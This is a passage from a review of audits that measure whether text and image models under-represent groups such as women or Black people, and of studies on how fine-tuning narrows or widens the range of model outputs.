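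*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of the field, found that automated audits often define fairness as equal representation without adequately justifying that target.

OpenAI also checked for unwanted variety, using prompts such as "the founding fathers", whose demographics are known from history and for which the right entropy is therefore zero. It counted how often the pictures had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o scored 97%. This check is a useful complement to the entropy score, which a developer could otherwise raise by adding random diversity to every picture. It does not cover the many prompts, such as "a doctor in Norway", for which some variety is right but equal shares are not.

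The addendum gives neither the number of prompts nor any confidence intervals, so readers can't judge how precise the comparison is. Neither OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) reports a test of demographic representation. The evaluations in the 2.5 card measure how often the system blocks prohibited images, such as violent or sexual ones. OpenAI may test representation internally, but the public can't tell from these documents whether the East Asian share has recovered.

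### Precision and recall

Auditors who have a collection of real examples but no suitable list of categories can compare those examples directly with the model's outputs. The standard score for image generators, the Fréchet Inception distance, compares the means and covariances of the two collections' embeddings. Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, showed that this single number can't distinguish missing outputs from poor ones. One of their models drew convincing handwritten digits but left some digits out, while another drew all ten badly, and the two models received almost the same score.

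Sajjadi and colleagues replaced the single score with two. Precision describes how much of the model's distribution the reference can account for, and recall describes how much of the reference the model can account for. If the model gives some kinds too much probability and others too little, there is no unique way to divide the mismatch between the two, so they compute a curve by varying a weight λ:

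precision = Σ min(λ*p*, *q*)

recall = Σ min(*p*, *q*/λ)

At λ = 1, precision and recall both equal 1 minus the total variation distance, which is 0.80 for the four regions. As λ approaches zero, recall approaches the combined reference share of the kinds the model can produce. For the regions this limit is 100%, because the model writes a few stories even about the west. The maximum recall therefore falls below 100% when a kind is missing, but not when it is only too rare.

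Sajjadi and colleagues tested the method by comparing a reference collection of photographs of five kinds of object with collections that contained between one and ten kinds. Recall rose until the second collection included all five, and precision fell as further kinds were added. The collections with four and six kinds had similar Fréchet distances, but their curves showed that the first lacked something and the second had something extra. In practice the method sorts all the images into 20 clusters and compares the share of each collection that falls in each cluster. An average cluster holds 5% of the images, so a group that makes up 1% of them will often share a cluster with more common images, and its loss may not show.

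*Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) uses nearest neighbours instead of clusters. It draws a ball around each generated image, extending to that image's third-nearest generated neighbour. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside balls drawn the same way around real images. The main experiments used 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images.

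Precision and recall behaved as expected when the researchers restricted a face generator's random noise to more typical values, a technique called truncation. The faces became cleaner and more alike, so precision rose and recall fell, reaching zero under full truncation. An object generator had very low recall for lemons and broccoli, although their Fréchet distances were good. Lemons vary little, so a model can miss much of their variation without moving far from the average.

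In this version, an isolated generated image gets a huge ball, which may enclose many real images that look nothing like it. *Rarity Score* (2022) warns that this can inflate recall. To address the problem with outliers, *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) proposes drawing the balls around the real images and counting how many contain at least one generated image, a measure called coverage.

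These nearest-neighbour measures don't account for how often the model reaches a region. Suppose 2% of real images show some trait but only 0.2% of generated images do. A sample of 50,000 generated images would still contain about 100 with the trait, which may be enough to reach most of the real examples.

### How much human fan fiction do models reach?

Even a new sample of human writing would not reach everything that people have written, so Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, judge a model against such a sample. They compare the model's outputs and an equally large second sample of human texts with the same human reference sample. A reference text counts as reached if at least one text in the sample being compared lies within a fixed distance of it, measured on embeddings. That distance is the median gap between a reference text and its fifteenth-nearest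 neighbour.

They applied this to three tasks: uses for a rope, lists of ten unrelated words, and Harry Potter fan fiction of 200 to 250 words. Five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, none released after early 2025, produced the outputs. For the rope and fan fiction tasks, each sample contained 2,000 texts, and for the word lists it contained 500. Averages over the models and 50 random divisions of the human data were:

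| Share of the human reference reached | Rope uses | Word lists | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models at temperature 0.3 | 20.8% | 22.0% | 39.9% |
| Models at temperature 1 | 49.5% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Second human sample | 88.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% |

At temperature 1, the models' stories therefore covered about 60% as much of the human fan fiction as a second human sample did. Individual model stories were not unusual, since about 96% of them lay close to some human story, compared with 90% of the stories in the second human sample. The models' stories were concentrated where human stories were most common, and larger models did no better.

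The gap was wider among unusual texts. Stories from Qwen 2.5 7B, the best model for fan fiction, covered 62% as much as human stories did overall, but only 41% as much among the 30% of stories farthest from the others. Larger samples didn't close the gap. Yang and colleagues pooled all 20,000 stories from every model and temperature, and these still covered only 79% as much as 2,000 human stories.

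Each reference text is either reached or missed, so the researchers could read both sets. Qwen reached 1,085 stories and missed 915. A character from the books appeared in 89% of the reached stories and 60% of the missed ones, while characters from outside the series appeared in 10% and 19%, respectively. The missed stories also had less dialogue and more sentence fragments.

Romances between a man and a woman were somewhat more common among the reached stories (32% against 26%, *p* = 0.002), as were stories centred on families (32% against 26%, *p* = 0.006). Yang and colleagues tested 20 features and reported uncorrected *p*-values. With a Bonferroni correction, the difference in romances is barely significant and the difference in family stories is not. The differences in characters are far too large to be due to chance.

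The models reached less than people did with three different embedding programs and at every distance threshold tested, but the size of the gap is less certain. The fan fiction ratio rose from 0.36 at a strict threshold to 0.82 at a loose one. Reaching a story also doesn't mean reproducing its plot. When people and language models judged pairs of nearby texts, they found clearly similar events in only 32% of the pairs that counted as reached, compared with 42% of the closest human pairs.

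The comparison probably also exaggerates the models' shortfall. Yang and colleagues gave the models a one-line request for a Harry Potter story, while the human writers chose their own premises and published on a fan site. The same author may appear in both human samples, which would make it easier for one sample to cover the other. The models' stories were also sampled with top-p set to 0.9. Part of the shortfall may therefore come from the prompt and the settings, and the data can't separate their effects from those of the models.

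## Do models show minority groups less often than they occur in the world?

Models often under-represent minority groups, but not always. Recent audits find that image models show too few women in male-dominated jobs and too few Black people. Language models that generate fictional workers also include too few Black people, but they tend to include a larger share of Hispanic and Asian people than the workforce does, and in some jobs a far larger share of women.

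Most of these audits prompt models for people in particular occupations, because governments publish figures on who holds each job. The usual reference distribution is from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which estimates the share of women and of each racial group in hundreds of occupations. An influential early study by Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) reports that the study found that prompts naming an occupation produced people who matched historical stereotypes more closely than they matched the current workforce. Later audits cover many more occupations and newer models.

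### Women in four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown tested four versions of Stable Diffusion that anyone can download. They chose ten occupations that have historically been mostly male and ten that have been mostly female. They put each occupation into five gender-neutral prompts, such as "a headshot of a firefighter", and generated 20 images per prompt with each version, for 8,000 images in all. The program DeepFace then labelled each image as showing a man or a woman.

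If the models had matched the BLS figures for 2023, about half of the people in the images would have been women. The approximate shares of women, worked out from the published averages, were:

| | All 20 jobs | Historically female jobs | Historically male jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 50% | 81% | 20% |
| SD 1.5 | 23% | 40% | 6% |
| SD 2.1 | 23% | 41% | 4% |
| SDXL | 19% | 35% | 3% |
| SD 3 Medium | 30% | 55% | 5% |

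The average shortfall of women ranged from 20 percentage points in SD 3 Medium to 31 in SDXL. The paper's abstract gives a range of 20 to 46 points, but the upper figure applies only to the historically female jobs. The shortfall in percentage points is largest in those jobs, but women's representation ratio was lower in the historically male jobs, at about 0.15 to 0.3, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 in the historically female ones. SD 3 Medium's better overall score came entirely from the historically female jobs, and in the other jobs it drew no more women than the oldest version did.

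Women are 48% of US scientists in the BLS data but between 1% and 18% of the scientists in the generated images. But the BLS category is very broad. Gupta and Brown put the share of women at about 20% among physicists, 50% among biologists and 75% among psychologists. If a model drew every scientist as a physicist, 18% could be close to the real share for that field, though 1% is too low by any of these figures. The reference figure for "cleaner" is also broad, because it averages janitors, who are 29% women, and housekeepers, who are 89% women. The models showed 8% to 20% women among cleaners, which is below even the share for janitors.

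Women make up 9% of US pilots. The three older versions of Stable Diffusion showed women in 12% to 20% of their pictures of pilots, but the newest version, SD 3 Medium, showed women in only 2%.

DeepFace's gender labels are a weak point. One of the researchers checked 50 images and agreed with DeepFace on 48, which is consistent with an error rate between 0.5% and 14%. Even if DeepFace mislabeled 14% of the images, and every error labeled a woman as a man, that would not explain the overall shortfall of women. But the researchers ran DeepFace in a mode that returns a label even when it finds no face, so a firefighter in a mask or a mechanic seen from behind still counted as a man or a woman. They also generated all images at 512 by 512 pixels, although SDXL and SD 3 Medium were designed for 1024 by 1024. The lower resolution could have affected both the images and the labels, which makes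 SDXL's last place less certain.

Gupta and Brown also report that newer versions are more sensitive to wording. Across the five phrasings, the share of men had an average standard deviation of 9.6 points in SD 1.5 and 13.3 in SD 3 Medium. With only 20 images per phrasing, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of up to 11 points, so larger samples are needed to confirm the trend.

The newest of the four versions dates from 2024, so the researchers also generated 20 images for each of five occupations with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. Women made up 30% of the people in these images, close to the 33% average for the five occupations in the workforce and about twice the share in the Stable Diffusion images. Errors in opposite directions partly offset each other in that average. Women were 30% of GPT-image-1's firefighters, compared with 8% of real firefighters, and 65% of its nurses, compared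 with 87% of real nurses. With only 20 images per occupation, the share for each occupation has a margin of error of about 20 points.

### Do other image audits agree?

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, covers commercial systems from Google, OpenAI, Amazon and five other companies. Contreras works for Aymara, whose software wrote the prompts and scored the images. There were 75 prompts, 25 for each of three types of profession, and each model generated one image per prompt. After ten refusals, this left 965 images. The averages over all the models were:

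| Type of profession | Men in the US workforce | Men in the images | Representation ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typically male | 81.1% | 93.0% | 0.37 |
| No strong association | 49.8% | 68.3% | 0.63 |
| Typically female | 17.0% | 22.5% | 0.93 |

Contreras concludes that the models exaggerate both kinds of stereotype, and reports 5.6 points fewer men in the typically female professions than in the labour data. The paper's averages show about 5.5 points more men, so the reported sign appears to be wrong. The difference is not statistically significant with either sign. The data do support a surplus of men in the other two groups of professions.

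An overall share can hide large differences between professions. Runway's Gen-4 drew 46.7% men overall, but 96% in typically male professions and 4% in typically female ones. Amazon's Nova Canvas drew 64% and 37.5% men in the same two groups, and it received the highest fairness score because the score rewards equal shares. Compared with the workforce, it drew 17 percentage points too few men in typically male professions and about 20 points too many in typically female ones. Google's Imagen 4 was at least as close to the workforce as Nova Canvas in all three groups of professions.

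The audit used one image per prompt, so it can't estimate any model's output distribution for a single profession. The reference figures may also be unreliable, because Contreras obtained them by asking four language models to look up labour statistics and taking the median of their answers.

In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) generated 200 images for each of 575 occupations with each of five models from the Stable Diffusion and Flux families. BLS figures were available for 365 of the occupations. Their published percentages imply that, depending on the model, the male majority was exaggerated in 79% to 88% of mostly male occupations, and the female majority in only 41% to 63% of mostly female ones. This comparison counts any change in the majority's share, however small, so it shows the direction of the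 errors but not their size.

All three audits found too few women in pictures of jobs that men dominate, but their results differ for jobs that women dominate. Men made up 57.6% of the people that Gupta and Brown's models drew in historically female jobs, reversing the real majority, but only 22.5% in Contreras's typically female professions.

Different models could explain part of this, but SD 3 Medium appears in two of the audits. Gupta and Brown found that women made up 58% of its nurses. Girrbach and colleagues found an average of 96% women for nursing jobs across five models, so SD 3 Medium must have drawn at least 80% women even if the other four drew only women. The two audits used different prompts, image sizes and classifiers. Girrbach and colleagues also cropped each person from the picture, allowed the classifier to answer "unclear", and discarded images in which nobody had a recognizable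 gender. Their classifier made one mistake on 229 photographs with human labels. The reversal that Gupta and Brown report may therefore be partly due to their method, but the shortage of women in mostly male jobs appears in all three audits.

### Race in generated portraits

Mucher and colleagues generated 100 portraits per prompt with each of three models and compared them with US census figures for the surname, place or job in the prompt. US anti-discrimination law treats these details as proxies for race, so a lender that refuses mortgages in certain neighbourhoods, for example, may be discriminating by race. For each racial group, the researchers chose surnames, places and jobs in which that group was especially well represented.

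All three models under-sampled Black people. Google's Imagen 4 Fast had the largest shortfalls. Only 172 of its 15,000 portraits (1.1%) were labeled Black, and it fell below the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%. The gap was widest for surnames and places where more than 40% of people are Black. For example, when asked for a person from Baltimore, it drew White people far more often than their share of the city's population.

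The models matched the census closely on surnames that point to one national origin. For Schmidt, Chen and Kim, the total variation distance from the census was below 0.1 for every model. The models did worse on names such as Charles, which Black and White Americans share. A model that gives the same answer nearly every time can match the census almost perfectly for a name like Kim, but not for one like Charles.

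The models over-represented different groups. Imagen 4 Fast and Flux Schnell drew too many White people, while Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo drew too few. Stable Diffusion drew too many Asian people, including among chief executives and actors, but too few Asian nail technicians. Its average distance from the census was 0.45, compared with 0.31 for the other two models. With 100 images per prompt, a model that matched the census exactly would average roughly 0.06 by chance.

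Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash assigned the racial labels. On 300 images, it agreed with two human reviewers at a Cohen's kappa of 0.715, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the reviewers agreed with each other at 0.786. Agreement was much lower for the label Hispanic, at 0.463 on a similar scale, mostly because Gemini used it for people the reviewers called White. The Hispanic figures are therefore unreliable. The shortage of Black people is a more reliable finding, since few of the disagreements about the Hispanic label involved Black people.

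In all three models, portraits labeled Black also resembled one another more than portraits of other groups did. Their average skin lightness, on a scale from 0 (darkest) to 100 (lightest), was 31.5 in Stable Diffusion, 48.0 in Flux and 50.1 in Imagen. Two models could therefore show the same share of Black people but differ in how often they show dark skin.

Prompts that mention no job, name or place can produce even less variety. Balestrio used four such prompts, including "a person" and "someone", with the word "photorealistic" added, and generated 1,600 images with each of two commercial models. DeepFace classed 96.4% of the people as White. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image produced nobody classed as Black, which puts the share below 0.2% with 95% confidence if the images are independent. GPT Image 1.5 produced 38 people classed as Black and six classed as Asian. The study doesn't compare these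 shares with a population, but both models' shares of Black people are far below the share among US residents, which is about 13%.

Some of those labels are doubtful. Gemini's people had average skin tones between 4.2 and 5.1 on the ten-step Monk scale, depending on the prompt, which is hard to reconcile with a group labeled 96% White. The results for gender were clearer. Women made up 94% of the people in Gemini's pictures but only 29% of those in GPT's. GPT's results also depended heavily on wording, with men in 99% of its pictures of "a human being" but only 27.5% of its pictures of "someone". An audit that used just one of these prompts could have concluded that GPT under-samples women or that it under-samples men, depending on the prompt.

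### The bias amplification paradox

Image models often seem to exaggerate the imbalances in their training data, even though they learn to imitate that data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, studied this in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training images and captions were public. For each of 62 occupations, they compared the share of women in 500 training images whose captions named the occupation with the share in images generated from four simple prompts.

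If *G* is the percentage of women in the generated images and *T* the percentage in the training images, they define the amplification for an occupation as

amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones. These shares are 25 and 40 percentage points below an even split, so the amplification is 15 points. Amplification averaged 12.57 points across all occupations and prompts for version 1.4.

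The captions explain much of the gap. People often mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that stated the gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. The prompts never stated gender, so they corresponded only to the training images whose captions also left it out.

For example, women were 40% of the engineers in training images whose captions mentioned gender, and 10% in those whose captions did not. Women were 25% of the engineers overall, so the two groups must be about equal in size. A model that had learned these proportions perfectly would draw 10% women when asked for "an engineer", because that prompt doesn't mention gender. The model would appear to exaggerate the imbalance when compared with the overall 25%, even though it had exactly matched the training images with ungendered captions.

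Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with training captions that were closer to the prompts:

| Training captions used | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 points |
| Those that don't mention gender | 8.66 points |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Those most similar to the prompts that don't mention gender | 4.35 points |

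Matching the captions in both ways removed about two thirds of the apparent amplification. The rest varied with the prompt, at 1.1 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.7 for "A portrait photo of". Wording could even change which gender was more common, as portraits of attorneys mostly showed men and pictures of attorneys at work mostly showed women.

In a final test, the researchers used the original training captions as prompts, and the amplification fell to 0.68 points. But most of these captions stated the gender, and the model's output almost always matched it. For captions that didn't mention gender, the amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better measure of how far the model departs from its data. The averages also leave out occupations in which the majority gender changed, and these include some of the model's largest errors.

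Users still face the same shortage of women, since they do type prompts such as "a photo of an engineer", but these findings affect the remedy. Adding more pictures of women captioned "female engineer" may do little for prompts that just use the word "engineer". Seshadri and colleagues suggest collecting or rewriting captions so that they resemble what users type.

### Imaginary workers in 41 occupations

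Language models make different errors when they describe workers in text. van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Generating the Modal Worker*, asked four models for profiles of people in 41 US occupations. GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and Mistral-medium each wrote 10,000 profiles per occupation, and DeepSeek V3.1 wrote 1,000. Each request started a new session, and each profile had to include a name, age, gender and ethnicity, among other details.

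Compared with BLS figures for 2023, the average differences across models and occupations were:

| Group | Difference from the workforce |
|---|---|
| White | −31 points |
| Black | −9 points |
| Hispanic | +17 points |
| Asian | +12 points |

The 31-point gap for White workers is probably overstated. BLS also counts Hispanic workers under a race, usually White, so its four shares add up to more than 100%, whereas fewer than 1% of the profiles have more than one label. A model that represented every worker correctly but wrote only "Hispanic" where BLS records both would therefore seem to under-represent White workers. The four differences add up to −11 points instead of zero, which suggests that double counting accounts for about 11 of the 31 points.

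The paper estimates that about a third of US cooks are multiracial, and it concludes that the models show almost no multiracial people. But most of that third are probably Hispanic workers whom BLS also counts as White, an overlap the paper treats as multiracial identity.

The shortage of Black workers is smaller in percentage points but larger relative to their share of jobs. Black people hold about 13% of US jobs. If these occupations are typical, a nine-point shortfall means that Black people make up about 4% of the workers in the profiles, a representation ratio of 0.3. In GPT-4's profiles, Black people appeared mainly in a few occupations, such as security guard and bus driver.

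Profiles for some occupations had almost no variety. Gemini made 99.9% of housekeepers and 96% of cooks Hispanic. The share of Mistral's biologists who were Asian was 87 percentage points above the workforce figure. In the typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral gave every profile the same gender, so the other gender had a representation ratio of zero.

In 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model, most profiles had the gender that is less common in the workforce. In 20 of those 27, most profiles were of women. Women are 23% of US chefs, but they were 59% to 100% of the chefs that the four models generated. In technical jobs, Gemini overrepresented women the most. It made 85% of software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce, and 78% of engineers, compared with 15%. The six models that invented chief executives in Zheng and colleagues' experiment also overrepresented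 women. Truck drivers, construction workers and electricians were still usually men.

It is less clear whether the models over-sampled women in general. On a simple average, women's share of the outputs is slightly above their share of the workforce, but the paper's pooled regression puts it 6.1 points below for a typical occupation. In separate regressions for each model, three models are above the workforce share and Gemini is below it. The results for particular occupations are more informative than these overall figures.

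Gemini's profiles were racially varied, but their proportions didn't match the BLS figures. Their average racial entropy was 1.26, close to the 1.32 calculated from those figures, while the other three models scored between 0.62 and 0.83. However, in the regression, Gemini had the largest shortfall of White workers, at 44 points.

These figures all come from a single prompt. The name is the first item in the profile, and a name like "Maria Rodriguez" largely determines the gender and ethnicity the model then gives. A prompt that asked for the details in another order might produce a different mix.

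### Invented patients

In medicine, researchers can also compare model outputs with records of who gets each disease. Zack and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write many descriptions of patients with particular conditions and compared the patients' demographics with US disease figures. Of the patients it described with rheumatoid arthritis, 97% were women. The disease is two to three times as common in women as in men, so men should make up roughly a quarter to a third of patients. They made up only 3%, which gives a representation ratio of about 0.1. A doctor or student who learned from such cases might be slow to suspect the disease in a man.

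Xing and Gouliev (2025), in *First, Do No Harm (with LLMs)*, repeated the experiment with race and five newer models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote 100 cases for each of ten diseases. Xing and Gouliev instructed the models to follow the real distribution of patients and to avoid stereotypes.

Every model still differed significantly from the US figures for every disease. The researchers measured the deviation with a chi-square statistic, which adds up the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count. A model that matched the figures would average about 4. The models' averages ranged from 152 for GPT-4.1 to 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Matching the figures was difficult partly because each request produced a single patient. Over 100 requests, a model would have to choose each patient's race at random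 with the right probabilities, without seeing its earlier choices.

The paper reports the size of these deviations but not which groups were too rare. Its *p*-values strongly hint at the answer for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. Before correction for multiple tests, all five models have exactly the same *p*-value, which would be a strange coincidence unless each model gave all 100 patients the same race. The value fits a race that makes up about a third of real patients. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 also have matching *p*-values for prostate cancer, which fit a race that makes up about 15% of real patients.

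Both diseases are unusually common among Black Americans, so the patients were probably Black. If so, the models exaggerated a real difference in risk and almost never described patients of any other race. An audit of these cases would then find Black people heavily overrepresented, even though they are the group most consistently underrepresented in generated images and among invented workers.

### One dominant answer, several possible causes

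In most of these results, a model shows mostly one kind of person for each prompt. When that kind is the largest real group, as with male programmers, smaller groups appear too rarely. But when it is a smaller group that people associate with the subject, as with Black patients and prostate cancer, the majority disappears. Gemini's female engineers fit neither pattern, because men are both the real majority and the stereotype. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that Google overcorrected when it tried to increase diversity.

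These audits tested finished models, so they do not show which training stage is responsible. A low share of women or Black people could come from the pretraining data, fine-tuning or both. With commercial image generators, it could also come from software outside the model. Contreras thinks the most balanced systems probably rewrite prompts or filter images, in which case the audit measured that software as well.

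Similar errors in different companies' models don't settle the question either. Van der Linden and colleagues take the similarity among the four models they tested as a sign of shared influences such as common training data. But the companies also use similar fine-tuning methods, and all four models received the same prompt, which the researchers acknowledge could have affected them in the same way.

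Seshadri and colleagues' study comes closest to comparing training stages, because it tested two versions of Stable Diffusion, and version 1.5 had more training than version 1.4 on images selected for their quality. The average amplification was 12.57 points in version 1.4 and 12.07 in version 1.5, so the extra training made little difference to gender amplification. The comparison covers only one small step between two early image models, and it doesn't test the preference training and reinforcement learning used on current language models.

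## Does fine-tuning shrink the range of outputs?

In most comparisons, a fine-tuned model's answers are more alike than those of the model it came from. How much variety is lost depends heavily on the training data and the task, and some fine-tuning widens the range. Many of these studies measure only variety, so they don't show whether the earlier version was too varied. Others also compare the answers with a human reference, such as survey answers or workforce figures. Wright and colleagues found that the variety of factual claims rose from one release to the next, which can happen even if each model's range narrows during training.

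### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

The most detailed of these comparisons is the April 2026 study by Karouzos and colleagues, which measures variety alone. They tested the base model of Olmo 3, in its 7-billion-parameter size, and twelve fine-tuned versions from three lines of training:

- The Think models write out their reasoning before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training and reinforcement learning followed.
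- The Instruct models answer directly. They went through the same three stages, with examples from a wider range of sources.
- The six RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages. The Allen Institute applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The 15 tasks ranged from school mathematics and programming to summaries, stories and contested questions of value. For each prompt, the researchers generated 16 answers at temperature 0.6 with top-p at 0.95, removed any written reasoning, and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. These are the changes at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety:

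| | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Both full lines of training ended with about the same variety of outputs, although they lost variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep early drop in the Think models to their two teachers, since a model that imitates two similar teachers will acquire a similar range.

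Supervised fine-tuning of the Instruct model started from the Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's variety. The broader examples used for Instruct restored about 40% of that loss, leaving the model 38% below the base. Supervised fine-tuning therefore narrowed the range of the Think model but widened that of the Instruct model. Because one model was built from the other, the two results are not independent tests.

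The Vendi score expresses the variety in a set of answers as an equivalent number of completely different answers. Sixteen answers from the base model scored about 3.4, and 16 from the finished models scored about 1.8. For school mathematics, the score was 1.3. Some of the largest losses came on questions where people legitimately disagree. On PRISM, a collection of prompts about contested topics, the Think line lost 78% of its variety.

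Vocabulary often became more varied even as meaning became less so. In stories from the Think models, a measure of word-sequence variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The finished model writes similar stories in many different words, so anyone who measured only the wording would conclude that fine-tuning had made its output more varied.

When the researchers made the Think models skip their reasoning, accuracy fell sharply on harder tasks, but variety stayed about as low as before on almost every task. The loss of variety must therefore come mainly from the trained weights rather than from reasoning before answering.

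RL-Zero's 93% suggests that reinforcement learning does little harm by itself, but those models also changed less. Their stories were as varied as the base model's, and a language model judge preferred them to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97% for the Think and Instruct stories. RL-Zero models solved only 50–61% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for the finished Think model. Reinforcement learning can narrow outputs considerably where it rewards a specific result. On the same mathematics problems, it reduced the Instruct line's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's.

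### Removed errors and real narrowing

Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. For six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues calculated how much of the loss was real narrowing:

share of real narrowing = drop in distance among correct answers ÷ drop in distance among all answers

If the distance fell from 0.30 to 0.10 among all answers and from 0.20 to 0.10 among correct ones, half of the loss would be real narrowing. The actual share ranged from under 10% on the HumanEval programming tasks to 83.4% for format instructions. It was 38% on MBPP, another set of programming tasks.

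The low figure for HumanEval depends partly on how one compares programs. On a 0-to-1 measure of the distance between programs' code structures, the Think model's correct HumanEval programs averaged 0.53, while correct programs from the base and RL-Zero models reached 0.89 on MBPP. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that the Think model's correct solutions also became more alike in how they work.

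A user who needs many different good answers may still be better off with the fine-tuned model. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only outputs that were both good and different from one another. They gave 108 programming tasks to versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 and generated 32 programs per task. Each task specified the input but left the program's purpose open. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something for every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they always returned the same results.

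Suppose a base model writes 8 valid programs, all different, in 32 attempts, and a fine-tuned model writes 28 valid programs, 16 of them distinct, in the same number of attempts. The fine-tuned model has produced twice as many distinct valid programs, but 12 of its 28 are repeats, compared with none of the base model's 8.

Shypula and colleagues found that every kind of fine-tuning raised their combined score for quality and variety above the base model's. Models trained with reinforcement learning scored clearly higher than those with supervised fine-tuning alone. Among valid programs, however, preference-trained models produced more duplicates than models with supervised fine-tuning. The combined score also counts a valid program and a broken one as different, so part of the gain may reflect more valid programs.

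The results for 100 story prompts were similar. A language model judge rated the fine-tuned models' stories as much more alike than the base models', and the fine-tuned models ranked higher on variety only when the researchers weighted it by quality. The study has no human reference, but its results for valid programs are directly relevant to under-sampling. Producing more legitimate outputs overall doesn't correct the proportions if some are becoming rarer relative to others.

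### Does output length explain the loss?

Fine-tuned models often write longer answers than base models, and length affects most measures of variety. A long text has to reuse common words, so its share of different words tends to fall. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) argue in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* that earlier comparisons neglected this problem. Their measure adds up the entropy of the model's next-token choice at every step, including the choice to stop, and averages the total over many answers. They prove that this average equals the entropy of the complete answer, including its length.

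Fine-tuning can lower the entropy per token but raise the total entropy if it also makes answers longer. Suppose a base model writes 100-token answers with an average entropy of 0.6 per token, and a fine-tuned model writes 400-token answers with an average of 0.2. The fine-tuned model's entropy per token is a third of the base model's, but its total entropy per answer is higher, at 80 compared with 60.

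Accounting for length changed the results but didn't reverse them. Cheng and colleagues compared several families of models on sentence completion, mathematics, code and stories. Fine-tuning generally reduced entropy, by amounts that depended strongly on the task. Base models often became more predictable per token in their longer answers, while fine-tuned models usually didn't. After the researchers controlled for length, model family and prompt, the relationship between entropy per token and variety in meaning was nearly three times as strong in fine-tuned models as in base models.

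This is a good reason not to infer a loss of meaning from a loss of entropy. But a stronger relationship doesn't show that fine-tuned models produce a wider range of meanings, and the study has no human reference. Karouzos and colleagues measured meaning directly and concluded that length could not explain their ranking of the Olmo models.

### Approaching the human level from either side

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compare models with people. They divide the chance that two of a model's answers to the same question match by the chance that two people's answers match:

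collision ratio = Σ *q*² ÷ Σ *p*²

Here *q* is an answer's share of the model's outputs and *p* is its share among people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, as measured by the order-2 Hill number. A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are more spread out than people's, which the paper calls over-dispersion.

The experiments used four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families and answers from three large surveys of political and social attitudes. Before further training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so they repeated themselves too often. After enough supervised fine-tuning on people's answers, all four had ratios close to 1. For computer programs, where the researchers measured structural similarity instead of exact matches, the starting ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Fine-tuning on human-written programs moved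 the ratios towards 1, whether they started above or below it.

Skobelev and colleagues also show why training on a limited sample can err either way. Imagine repeating the training on many random samples of human answers. The model's share for each answer will vary between runs and average *p* + *b*, where *b* is a systematic error. The expected chance of a match is then

Σ *p*² + variance + Σ *b*² + 2Σ *pb*

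where the variance is summed over all the answers. The variance and Σ *b*² can only make the model more repetitive. The last term is negative when the errors take probability away from common answers, and it can outweigh the other two. The researchers confirmed this by training many small models on two artificial languages with known probabilities, and found errors in both directions.

They also prove that the gap between Σ *q*² and Σ *p*² cannot exceed the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the human distribution. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers trains the model to reduce this divergence. A model that learns the human distribution well enough must therefore reach the human level of variety.

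These results show that supervised fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's outputs, but not what ordinary commercial fine-tuning does. All four models had already been through commercial fine-tuning before the experiments began, and the new examples came from the same population used as the reference. The collision ratio also barely changes when a model under-samples a rare answer. If 2% of people give an answer and a model gives it 0.2% of the time, and all other responses from both are the same, the ratio is only 1.04, although the rare answer's representation ratio is 0.1.

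### Cultural flattening

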